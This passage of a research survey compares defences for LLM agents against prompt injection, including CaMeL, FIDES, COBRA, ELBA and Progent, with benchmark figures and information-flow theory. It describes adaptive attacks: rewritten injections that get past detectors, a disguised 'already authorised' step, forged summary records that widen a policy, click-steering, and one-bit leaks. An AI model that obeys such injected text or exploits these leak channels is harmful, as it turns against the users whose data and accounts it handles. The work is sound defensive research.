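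Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack runs for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had passed from one agent to another. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, one of the newer models, even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's resistance.

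## What if the next step depends on untrusted data?

A planner can write its plan in advance if it can choose the right steps without seeing the data, but many requests don't allow this. For example, an assistant told to create a calendar event only if someone has asked for a meeting can't choose its steps until the mail has been read, and that mail may include messages from strangers. Costa and colleagues worked out which tasks have this problem, and their system FIDES handles it by letting a very small amount of untrusted information reach the planner.

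### Three tasks on one mailbox

Let D be the set of situations an agent might face, such as all the possible contents of a mailbox. Let S(d) be the set of tool-call sequences, each with a final answer, that solve the task in situation d. A task is data-independent if at least one sequence works in every situation:

```
⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅     (intersection over all d in D)
```

Otherwise the task is data-dependent, and the agent has to observe some results to succeed. Costa and colleagues give three examples:

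- **Forward:** read the top three emails and send them to someone on Slack.
- **Summarise:** summarise the top three emails and send the summary on Slack.
- **Schedule:** check whether the top three emails contain a request for a meeting and, if so, create the calendar event.

Forwarding and summarising emails are data-independent tasks, because the same tool calls work whatever the emails contain, as long as a call can refer to an earlier result by name. Scheduling is data-dependent, because whether the agent should create an event depends on what the emails contain.

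Costa and colleagues then ask which planners can do each task under the informal rule that a tool call is safe if the model generated it from trusted inputs. They treat all the emails as untrusted. The basic agent loop can do all three tasks but breaks the rule each time, because the model has already read the emails when it requests the next call. A planner that sees only a variable name instead of the emails can forward them safely. To summarise them, it also needs a quarantined model. An email could still trick that model into writing an empty summary. The rule permits this because it covers the choice of call, not the text inside it.

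For scheduling, the quarantined model can find out whether anyone wants a meeting, but its answer goes into a variable that the planner can't see. The table is based on the assumption that a planner opens a variable when it has no other way to finish the task.

| Planner | Forward | Summarise | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | breaks the rule | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
| Variables | follows the rule | breaks the rule | breaks the rule |
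| Variables and a quarantined model | follows the rule | follows the rule | breaks the rule |
| The same, with answers of limited size | follows the rule | follows the rule | follows a relaxed rule |

No planner, however capable, could do this task while following the strict rule in the last column. A planner with the guarantee that Wu and colleagues proved for their design would create the event equally often whether or not anyone had asked for a meeting, so it has to give up part of that guarantee to do the task.

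How often this matters depends on the work. Costa and colleagues sorted the AgentDojo tasks by hand:

| Tasks | Data-independent | Data-independent with a quarantined model | Data-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19.0% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

A data-dependent task is harmless if the data it depends on is trusted. In one banking task, the user wants a new password if the account shows a suspicious transaction. FIDES gave the planner the trusted amounts and dates but hid the untrusted subject lines. The planner flagged a large payment as suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without breaking any policy.

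### Hiding a result only when reading it would taint the conversation

The original dual-LLM pattern hides every tool result from the planner. FIDES hides a result only when adding it would make the conversation's label stricter, which is written ℓ ⋢ c for a result with label ℓ and a conversation with label c. It checks each field separately, so the planner might see when an email arrived, with variables in place of the subject and body. Once the conversation is untrusted, hiding more untrusted text would not protect integrity any further, so FIDES shows the text unless that would narrow the conversation's set of permitted readers.

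*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to agents that use a web browser. In the paper's example, a shop's page contains the name and price of a pair of earphones, a customer review with an injected instruction, and the user's saved card number. The planner sees the name and price, but it sees only variables in place of the review, which is untrusted, and the card number, which is private. If the agent asks to see the card number, the system reveals it and narrows the conversation's permitted readers to the user and the shop, but the review stays hidden.

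Like CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading its contents. But FIDES chooses one call at a time instead of writing the whole program first, so it can react to any results it is allowed to read. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that hiding results in variables lets the agent complete more tasks and ask for human approval less often, especially in data-independent tasks.

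### Answers of limited size

For the scheduling task, FIDES lets the planner open an answer from the quarantined model if the answer has a fixed form. The task takes five calls:

1. The planner requests the three emails, which go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
3. It opens the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
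5. It creates the event from that variable without seeing the details.

The software that runs the quarantined model allows only output that fits the required form. An email with injected instructions can still change the answer from no to yes, but it can't make the model output a sentence.

FIDES records this restriction in the label. It orders types of answer by how much information they can carry:

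```
yes/no  ⊑  choice from a fixed list  ⊑  free text
```

If the emails are private, the answer in the second step has the label (untrusted, private, yes/no). When FIDES combines two labels, it joins their types as well as their integrity and confidentiality parts. A policy can then block the creation of an event based on untrusted free text but allow it based on an untrusted yes or no.

This is the relaxed rule in the table. Untrusted data has influenced the call, so the call breaks the strict rule. Costa and colleagues consider the exception acceptable because the influence is at most one bit, and a yes or no on its own is unlikely to carry an injection. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a list of eight gives an attacker at most three bits, far too few to encode an instruction. They demonstrate the technique only on worked examples, and they left it out of the version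 of FIDES they ran on AgentDojo because most of the tasks didn't need it.

In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built agents whose planner can receive numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, but never free text from untrusted data. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The planner receives the median scores and the number of reviews. In their bug-fixing agent, it receives the type of bug, the file's number in a list, and the lines to look at. No injection succeeded against either agent, or against a third that schedules meetings.

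Jacob and colleagues judge a type by whether it can express an instruction, whereas FIDES measures how much information it can hold. An unbounded integer could encode an entire book, but the planner would have to decode it before it could follow any instructions in it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to rule out this kind of attack.

Some tasks need a wider channel between the agent that reads untrusted data and the agent that acts. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested agents that fix bugs from reports by untrusted users. One agent reads the report, and another edits the code without seeing the report. With no communication between them, they fixed none of the bugs. When the first agent could send the second hints of up to 100 characters, they fixed 62.5%, about as many as an ordinary agent with no protection (61.2%). Longer hints made the system more useful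 but also easier to attack. Even 100 characters are enough for a short instruction, so the design has no formal guarantee. It relies on a detector and on the difficulty of overriding a strong model with so little text.

### What a single bit can still do

Capacity measures how much information an attacker can pass to the planner, which is a poor guide to how much harm the attacker can do. Costa and colleagues suggest, for example, that the quarantined model could choose between scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply and forwarding the email. That choice carries less than two bits. But the attacker in the Project X example wanted mail forwarded, and one false answer is enough to select that action. If the planner also takes the recipient from the email, the attacker receives the forwarded mail. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would prevent this, however few bits the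 answer carries.

An attacker can influence the next step without injecting an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes attacks in which the agent mistakes data for a command from those that distort a judgement it makes from the data, such as a ranking of products. Limited answers help only against the first kind, and Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading information from their threat model. The median in their shopping agent would resist one fake review, but not if most of the reviews were fake.

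Labels on a call's arguments can miss this influence, as when an injection makes an agent pay the right landlord at the wrong time. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal study of dual-LLM agents, finds that tags that track data flow but not control flow are insufficient for some plans. FIDES records the influence because opening an answer adds its label to the conversation. The policy must then specify which calls may depend on an untrusted yes or no. Such dependence is easy to accept for adding a calendar entry, which the user can delete, but would be reckless for closing a bank account.

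### Planning ahead for an agent that operates a screen

A computer-use agent works through the same interface as a person. It looks at screenshots, clicks and types. Almost every step depends on what is on the screen, which may include adverts and strangers' posts, so such agents seem a bad fit for planning in advance. In January 2026, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless adapted CaMeL to them. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes a complete program before any model looks at the screen. The program then calls a quarantined vision model whenever it needs to know what is there. Each part of the plan follows the same pattern:

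- **Observe:** the program asks the vision model to describe the screen.
- **Verify:** a second quarantined call compares the description with a prediction that the planner wrote in advance, such as "a cookie banner is visible", and reports whether it holds.
- **Act:** depending on the verdict, the program clicks, types or moves to a fallback.

For example, if the user wants this month's weather forecast for Manchester, the planner doesn't know whether a browser is open or which site it shows. It writes a branch for each possibility, then further branches for finding a search box, dismissing a cookie notice and recovering from a click that had no effect. The plans become much larger than those for AgentDojo, where tools return structured data:

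| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | CaMeL on screen tasks, before NOVA | CaMeL-NOVA on screen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |

About half of the steps in a CaMeL-NOVA plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses, but they are worth having. With UI-TARS, a small vision model, the system solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 before Foerster and colleagues added the fallback pattern and other guidance on navigating a screen.

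On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop applications, CaMeL-NOVA reportedly retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves small models by up to 19%. Both figures use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

The 57% refers to 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved on its own. With the same model in the quarantined role, CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them, or 57%, within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The 19% is a relative gain, from 24.4% of tasks for UI-TARS alone with one attempt to 29.0% for CaMeL-NOVA with three. The 24.4% and 29.0% both include 30 tasks that OSWorld counts as solved by default. On the first attempt at the other 339, UI-TARS alone solved 60 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 51.

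Repeated attempts are less useful in practice than in a benchmark. A person or program has to identify which attempt succeeded, and on a real computer a failed attempt may already have changed a file or submitted a form. However, the 57% slightly understates how well CaMeL-NOVA compares with Claude on its own, since Claude would probably fail some of the 109 tasks if it had to repeat them.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues later tested a successor called COBRA on 361 desktop tasks, giving both COBRA and the ordinary agents five attempts (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic's Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% of the tasks as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA, so it completed about a quarter fewer tasks under isolation. UI-TARS, a small model, completed 23.5% alone and 36.8% with GPT-5 as the planner, evidently because a much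 stronger model did the planning.

Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES to screen-based tasks, where the planner chooses each step after seeing the latest yes-or-no verdict. Joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label, so the label doesn't record how many answers the planner has seen. A planner that keeps asking about the same variable could therefore learn its whole content, even though each answer reveals only one bit. To limit this, they allow at most five uses of each variable and 70 calls per run. Within five attempts, the adapted FIDES solved 40 of the 60 tasks and CaMeL-NOVA solved 39. But the FIDES planner has to reread the history at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

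### Why a click has no fixed meaning

False observations can steer a fixed plan into a branch the user didn't want, and an attacker has more options when the plan has more branches.

Policies for ordinary tools test arguments such as an email's recipient. A click gives a policy nothing meaningful to test, because it has only a position on the screen, and the same click can log the user in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is there. Foerster and colleagues therefore left policies out and tried to catch false observations by checking them against the page's underlying structure or with another model. The checks caught five or six of ten simulated attacks and wrongly stopped three or four of 17 harmless tasks.

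SPIDES interprets each click according to the site it affects. The user lists trusted sites, and the operators of those sites mark which parts of each page come from other people and which are private. SPIDES can then apply the trusted-action and permitted-readers policies, with sites among the possible readers. It treats every click that targets a trusted site as consequential, because the user may be logged in there. If an action violates either policy, SPIDES asks the user. On 28 purpose-built websites, it blocked all the attacks and completed 67.1–86.1% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. However, it needs labels that only a site's operator can provide, and ordinary web pages don't have them.

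COBRA instead checks the web request that a click produces. Before the run, the planner sets limits for each branch, such as which sites the agent may contact and what values it may send. A program between the browser and the internet compares every request with the current branch's limits. On a benchmark of 101 tasks, steering attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against an earlier dual-LLM agent and never against COBRA. COBRA also kept 97% of the earlier agent's performance on harmless tasks. But an attack counted as successful only if it broke the current branch's limits, so the result doesn't show whether the planner sometimes sets them too loosely.

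The limits also depend on how much information COBRA has about a site. On WASP, a benchmark by other researchers, it could at first restrict only which sites the agent contacted, and all 14 attacks that stayed within a permitted site succeeded. None succeeded once COBRA had a description of each site's operations. Even then, some important facts never appear in a request. A shop's checkout request may list the items without the total price, so COBRA has to read the price from the screen, where an advert could show a false one. COBRA also can't distinguish an abusive comment from a harmless one posted to the same address.

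### Doing whatever a document says

Branches and limited answers work only if the planner can list the possible next steps before any model reads the data. If the user asks the agent to do whatever a document says, the planner can't list the steps in advance because they are in the document. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data.

Letting the quarantined model choose among all the available tools doesn't solve the problem, because whoever wrote the document could then choose among them too. This happened in the banking test by Garby and colleagues, where the planner wrote a branch for every kind of instruction. FIDES instead blocks whatever payment the file requests, a failure that Costa and colleagues describe as intended.

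In such a task, injected and legitimate instructions differ only in origin, and the user has asked the agent to obey both. Suppose the user tells the agent to complete today's tasks in a to-do app. If nobody else can write to the list, its items are trusted, and the planner can read them and act on them like any other request. If colleagues can add items and the system doesn't trust those colleagues, the same request fails under the same policy until the user endorses the list.

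## How much protection do these designs give, and at what cost?

Researchers have tested most of these designs on AgentDojo. The security results are excellent, but the task completion rates are much weaker. Both results depend on which tasks the benchmark contains and how it scores an attack.

### What AgentDojo counts as a successful attack

The version that Costa and colleagues used has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 36 injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. They paired each user task with every injection task in the same environment and planted the attacker's text in data that the agent might read while doing the user task. The banking environment has 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs.

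Each task comes with a program that checks whether the agent reached the goal. Attack success is the share of pairs of user and attacker tasks in which the agent carries out the attacker's task. Task completion is the share of user tasks the agent completes correctly. An injection that only makes the agent give up lowers task completion under attack but doesn't count as a successful attack.

The checking programs make mistakes, so Costa and colleagues reviewed the recorded attack successes by hand. In some cases, the program had counted a tool call that the policy engine blocked. In others, the agent had taken an action the policy permits, such as sending a Slack message with no web address in it. Garby and colleagues describe a travel task in which an agent that quotes hotel reviews word for word fails the check, because the program only searches for a piece of text. These errors make little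 difference for an unprotected agent, where 152 of 160 recorded successes were real, but none of the three successes recorded for FIDES with its policies on was real.

### FIDES with GPT-4o

The table shows the real successes and the share of tasks completed without attacks. All results are with GPT-4o. "Variables only" is a planner that can pass hidden results to tools but can never open them.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
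|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loop | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary loop with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Variables only, no policy checks | 0 | 47.5% | 43.0% | 57.4% | 38.1% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The rows with policy checks show zero successful attacks largely because Costa and colleagues labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark attacks. With those labels, an attack could have succeeded only through a fault in the software or a gap in the policies. The result confirms that the enforcement works, but not that a company would label its own data correctly, and a real attacker may write in a field that nobody thought to label.

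Without policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through because its planner could open an untrusted variable and continue. The much simpler tool filter, which removes unneeded tools before the run, let 20 through. Hiding data therefore gives FIDES no clear security advantage over the filter unless a policy also limits what the planner may do after opening a variable.

Averaged over the four suites, the ordinary loop completes 84% of tasks without policy checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completes 50% with the same checks. The exception is the travel suite, where few tasks need a tool that the policies would block. The checks therefore don't reduce the ordinary loop's completion rate there, but FIDES fails some tasks because GPT-4o handles variables badly.

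Task completion falls most in the banking and Slack suites. Even without policy checks, FIDES completes about 30 percentage points fewer of these tasks than the ordinary loop. Its planner could open any variable, so these failures are mostly due to the model, GPT-4o, which confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. Policy checks lower completion by another 12.5 points in banking and 16.2 in Slack. These two suites have by far the largest shares of data-dependent tasks. If an agent has to read an untrusted file to determine what to pay, the policy will block the payment however well the agent plans.

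A better model can reduce the first kind of loss. With o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary loop with checks grew from 8 to 16 points.

### CaMeL and RANDORI on banking tasks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking suite in 2026 with newer models. They compared it with RANDORI, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, their own small programming language with built-in label tracking. Each agent attempted the suite's 16 tasks three times.

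| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, of 48 | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 | 0 of 432 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

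The number of attacked runs varies for CaMeL because some didn't finish. Turning on CaMeL's policies cut the number of completed tasks almost in half with both models. RANDORI always enforces its rules, yet it completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies. It also resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

Part of the difference comes from endorsement, a decision to treat untrusted data as trusted. RANDORI's planner can write a program that endorses certain values, such as the payment details in a file the user has named. It makes this choice before the agent reads any outside data, so an injection can't trigger an endorsement. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, completed tasks fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Both successful attacks used endorsed data. The user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had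 replaced the file's contents.

RANDORI also tests and corrects each generated program on an invented bank account, and runs it on the real one only when it works. When a program fails, an agent usually shows the model the error message and asks for another attempt, but that message may contain untrusted data, which would taint the new plan.

The comparison somewhat favors RANDORI because RANDORI enforces only a subset of CaMeL's policies. The sample of sixteen tasks is also very small. The 95% confidence interval for CaMeL's 37.5% extends 26.6 points in each direction and overlaps with RANDORI's.

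Garby and colleagues classify 97 of the 144 banking pairs as ones where planning alone should defeat the attack, so only the other 47 test the enforcement of data-flow rules. Of RANDORI's 1,296 attacked runs, 873 therefore used the first group and 423 used the second. Both successful attacks were among the 423.

The same split shows that the benchmark gives little evidence about CaMeL's policies. Switching them on stopped the three attacks that had succeeded on the 47 harder pairs and two in the easier group, but it also nearly halved the number of completed tasks. A bank might well accept that loss to stop five fraudulent payments. But because so few attacks succeeded without the policies, AgentDojo can measure how much such policies reduce task completion far better than how much protection they add.

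### Agents that write type-checked programs

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) presents ELBA, a system that drops CaMeL's separation between planning and reading. The agent writes each step as a short program in Haskell, a language in which a program's type states what outside effects it can have. Before any tool runs, the compiler rejects any program with an effect that the developer hasn't permitted. While a permitted program runs, an existing Haskell library tracks the labels of everything the program has read and blocks calls that violate the policy. A program can also start a sub-agent and pass it the data just read, so ELBA can choose later steps based on earlier results.

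Garby and colleagues quote figures from an earlier version, in which ELBA was named TypeGuard. Policies reduced its completed Slack tasks from 15 to eight of 21, and CaMeL completed seven under the same conditions. Zhou and colleagues have since published results with newer models:

| Model | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
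| Opus 4.7 | 18 of 21 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 9 | 16 | 6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 16 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 14 | 8 | 13 | 4 |

The models were much better than GPT-4o, but ELBA still completed six to eight fewer tasks with the policies than without them, and CaMeL nine to 12 fewer. This supports the distinction in the FIDES results between mistakes, which better models make less often, and conflicts between the task and the rule, which remain. ELBA's lead over CaMeL is only a few tasks per model, but it also held across three styles of attack, where ELBA with policies completed 40 to 52 of the 105 pairs and CaMeL 22 to 30.

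None of these attacks succeeded against either system, even with the policies off. AgentDojo's planted texts no longer fool such models when they work within these designs, so the benchmark can't show how much protection a policy adds. The models may still be vulnerable to injection. Zhou and colleagues point out that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack system, consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences.

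They therefore simulated the worst case. Whenever a sub-agent received data with an injection, they deleted its task and left it only the attacker's text, as if the injection had completely taken over the model. With the policies off, 16–42% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the policies on, none succeeded in 735 runs for each of the four models. AgentDojo counted 29 of those runs as successful attacks, but in each one the agent had only opened a fixed web address, which leaked nothing. ELBA completed 40–48% of the user tasks in this test, compared with 67–76% without policies.

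This is better evidence for the policies than any number of failed injections, because it doesn't depend on how well the attacker can persuade a model. But it covers only the Slack tasks and one set of attacker goals.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built on the programming language Scala that works on a similar principle. Its compiler tracks which files, network connections and other resources each piece of code can reach. The agent's code can process secret data only with functions that can't reach any of these resources, so it can summarize a secret contract but can't send the summary anywhere. TACIT runs an ordinary agent loop with no separate planner. According to Garby and colleagues, it resisted all but one of 1,926 attacks across the four AgentDojo suites, and the exception was the scoring error with the hotel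 reviews. They add that TACIT and ELBA get no help from planning in advance, so every attack tests their enforcement.

### CaMeL's headline figure and running costs

CaMeL's best-known result is much higher than any from these reruns. As Narisetty and colleagues report it, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. In that result, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

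The 77% figure covers all four suites, while the reruns cover only banking or only Slack. The office suite has 40 of the 97 tasks, and hardly any of them are data-dependent, so a plan written in advance usually works. Banking and Slack together have 37 tasks and most of the conflicts with policies. The model also matters, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program without seeing the data. The 77% is a reasonable guide to what CaMeL can do in favourable conditions with a strong planner, but the 18 of 48 result is more relevant to a bank.

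These designs also take more computing. CaMeL uses 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent, according to figures cited by Narisetty and colleagues. ELBA takes about three times as long as CaMeL on AgentDojo, mainly because it calls a model again after reading data, whereas CaMeL writes one program at the start.

### The warning about fixed attacks

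In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues warned that confidence in these designs rests mostly on tests against attacks written before the defence existed. A real attacker can study the defence and adapt.

Readers have mistaken benchmark results for resistance to attackers before. Many earlier defences tried to detect injections or train models to ignore them, and most reported near-zero attack success on fixed benchmarks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues then adapted their attacks to 12 of these defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The benchmarks had measured resistance only to a known list of texts.

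Narisetty and colleagues argue that policy engines should be harder to defeat than detectors, but that researchers have to test this. An attacker can fool a detector just by rewording the attack, but getting past a policy engine requires reaching the goal through permitted calls or corrupting whatever sets the policy. In their proposed test, the attacker knows the full policy and tries to fake the origin of data, talk users into approving calls, and exploit indirect leaks.

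They then tried a small version on Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, served as the agent and also wrote the policies. The adapted attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the policy-writing model to permit it.

| Suite | Attack success, no defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
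| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent withstood the attack, but both the attack and the model were weak. On Slack, the adapted text did worse than the standard text, probably because disguising the order politely also made the agent less likely to follow it. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison because the small model ignored every injection there even without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues used only the first eight user tasks in each suite and a single template for the adapted attack. They didn't try computer-optimised text or an attack confined to calls that the policy already allows. However, Fei and colleagues did get Progent to widen its policy by passing forged records through a conversation summary.

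In this trial, mean task completion under attack fell sharply, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Completion did not fall in banking, but it fell by more than half in Slack. Progent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task, because it calls the policy-writing model after each tool call.

### An attacker that learns from its successes

In a later and broader test, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong language model automatically rewrote injections against ten defences and five agent models. In each round, the attacking model receives the best attempts so far with their success rates, proposes reasons why the others failed, and writes a new version. After six rounds, the program keeps the most successful version. The attacking model's input doesn't include the agent's reasoning or identify the defence in place.

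Detectors did badly. One filter, PIGuard, stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of the rewritten ones. One rewritten attack contained no instruction and looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account number on it, so a filter that searches for instructions would find nothing. A data-flow rule can still block the payment, because it checks where the account number came from.

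The table gives the share of tasks completed without attacks, followed by the success rate of the rewritten attacks, for banking, travel and Slack combined.

| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% / 52.4% | 63.2% / 7.7% | 26.3% / 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% / 8.7% | 73.7% / 1.5% | 52.6% / 1.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 63.2% / 34.7% | 57.9% / 3.6% | 28.1% / 0.3% |
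| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% / 16.5% | 78.9% / 4.6% | 38.6% / 0.5% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 70.2% / 1.8% | 63.2% / 0.5% | 40.4% / 0.5% |

CaMeL let through no attacks in banking or Slack with any model. Its few recorded failures all come from the travel suite, where the hotel-review check is known to give false positives, so some or all of them may not be real. But its task completion rate was 25 to 51 percentage points lower than the undefended agent's. Progent's was only 4 to 11 points lower, and it still stopped most attacks.

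The choice between these designs depends as much on the model as on the defence. For GPT-4o-mini, Progent prevents many attacks with only a small drawback. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted 98% of the rewritten attacks on its own, so CaMeL stops only about one more attack in a hundred, and it lowers task completion by 30 points. Someone worried about a more determined attacker may still prefer CaMeL, because better attacks would succeed more often against the undefended model but should not do so against CaMeL.

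Ma and colleagues' attacker is limited to six attempts and has no knowledge of the policy, whereas Narisetty and colleagues wanted an attacker that has studied it. The search for attacks on Progent also used a cheaper policy-writing model than the final test did, so an attacker who practised on the real configuration would probably do better. Ma and colleagues left out the office suite because its long documents often caused the agents to fail at both the user's task and the attacker's. They ran each test once, so small differences in the table mean little.

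### Tasks that require a change of plan

AgentDojo may also make these designs look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, so a defence can score well by holding the agent to its first plan. Costa and colleagues classed about 20 of the tasks as data-dependent, but a plan with one or two branches can handle many of those.

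*AgentDyn* has 60 open-ended tasks that involve GitHub, shopping and everyday errands. When Ma and colleagues ran Progent on them, completion fell from 46.7% with no defence to 6.7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 36.7% to 1.7% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. Progent had reduced completion only slightly on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o-mini, its security was also worse than on AgentDojo, and 12.7% of the rewritten attacks succeeded.

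CaMeL completed no *AgentDyn* tasks and let through no attacks, whichever model it used. Ma and colleagues cite this result from the benchmark's own tests and didn't repeat them, because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each suite. Its failure to complete any tasks is thus partly due to missing policies, which anyone using CaMeL in a new setting would also have to write.

A narrower data-flow rule did much better. ROPE, a system by several of the same researchers, checks only the sensitive arguments of a tool call, such as a payment's recipient, and blocks the call if any of those values comes from untrusted content instead of the user. On *AgentDyn*, a GPT-4o-mini agent completed 43.3% of the tasks with ROPE, close to the 46.7% it completed without a defense, and 2.9% of the rewritten attacks succeeded. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, completion fell further, from 36.7% to 25.0%, and 0.7%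 of the attacks succeeded. ROPE is less reliable on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where the standard attack succeeded 15.2% of the time with GPT-4o-mini.

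## Which guarantees are proved, and what can still leak?

Unlike a benchmark, which tests only its own attacks, a proof can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of, but only for a precisely defined property. For data flow, the standard property is noninterference, defined by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer in 1982, which means that changing a system's secret inputs changes nothing an outsider can see. The integrity version requires that changing untrusted inputs changes nothing the system is meant to protect. Wu and colleagues proved an integrity guarantee by showing that untrusted data cannot change the probability of any sequence of steps in their design.

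### Why one run is not enough

Suppose Alex's agent reads the confidential sales figures and then sends Marco a one-line message, "Lunch on Thursday?" Marco learns nothing about the figures if the agent would have sent the same message whatever they were. But if the agent would have suggested Friday after a bad quarter, and Marco knows this, he learns that the quarter wasn't bad. The same run can therefore leak information or not, depending on what the agent would have written if the figures had been different.

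Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, built a general theory on this observation. They represent a system by the set T of all the runs it can produce. An ordinary rule, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file, applies to runs one at a time, and a system obeys it if every run in T does. Noninterference has a different form:

```
for every run t in T, there is a run t′ in T such that
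    t′ has no secret inputs, and
    t′ has the same public inputs and outputs as t
```

A single run cannot pass or fail this test alone, because the test also involves t′. Clarkson and Schneider call a condition on the whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Some hyperproperties have nothing to do with secrets. For example, a limit on the mean response time within each run is an ordinary rule, but a limit on the mean over all runs is a hyperproperty, because one slow run is acceptable if the others are fast enough.

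Removing some of a system's possible runs can never break an ordinary rule, but it can break a hyperproperty. Suppose a system may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, but if a programmer removes the first two options, the system always outputs the secret. A policy engine also removes runs when it blocks calls, so its blocks can reveal information if they depend on secret data.

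Schneider's earlier theorem shows that a monitor that can only watch and halt a run can enforce only safety properties, so it cannot enforce noninterference. It must instead enforce a substitute that a single run can violate. A stricter substitute blocks everything that might reveal a secret. For example, it might block every public message after the agent has read private data, including harmless lunch invitations. A weaker substitute lets some leaks through.

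### Explicit secrecy in FIDES

For the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, Costa and colleagues chose a weaker substitute called explicit secrecy. It treats the tool calls in a run as a fixed recipe g that turns one state of the stored data into another. If d₁ ≈ d₂ means that two states look the same to an outsider, the condition is

```
if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)
```

The same recipe must give the same public result whatever the secrets are. A recipe that copies the sales figures into a message to Marco fails, because different figures would produce a different message. But the condition doesn't require that the agent would have chosen the same recipe if the secrets had been different.

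Information can therefore still flow indirectly. Suppose FIDES has stored two public web pages in variables, and its planner then reads the sales figures. The planner sends Marco the first page if sales rose and the second if they fell. The permitted-readers policy checks the label of the text and allows either message because both pages are public. Marco learns one bit about the figures, whether sales rose or fell, without receiving any of them.

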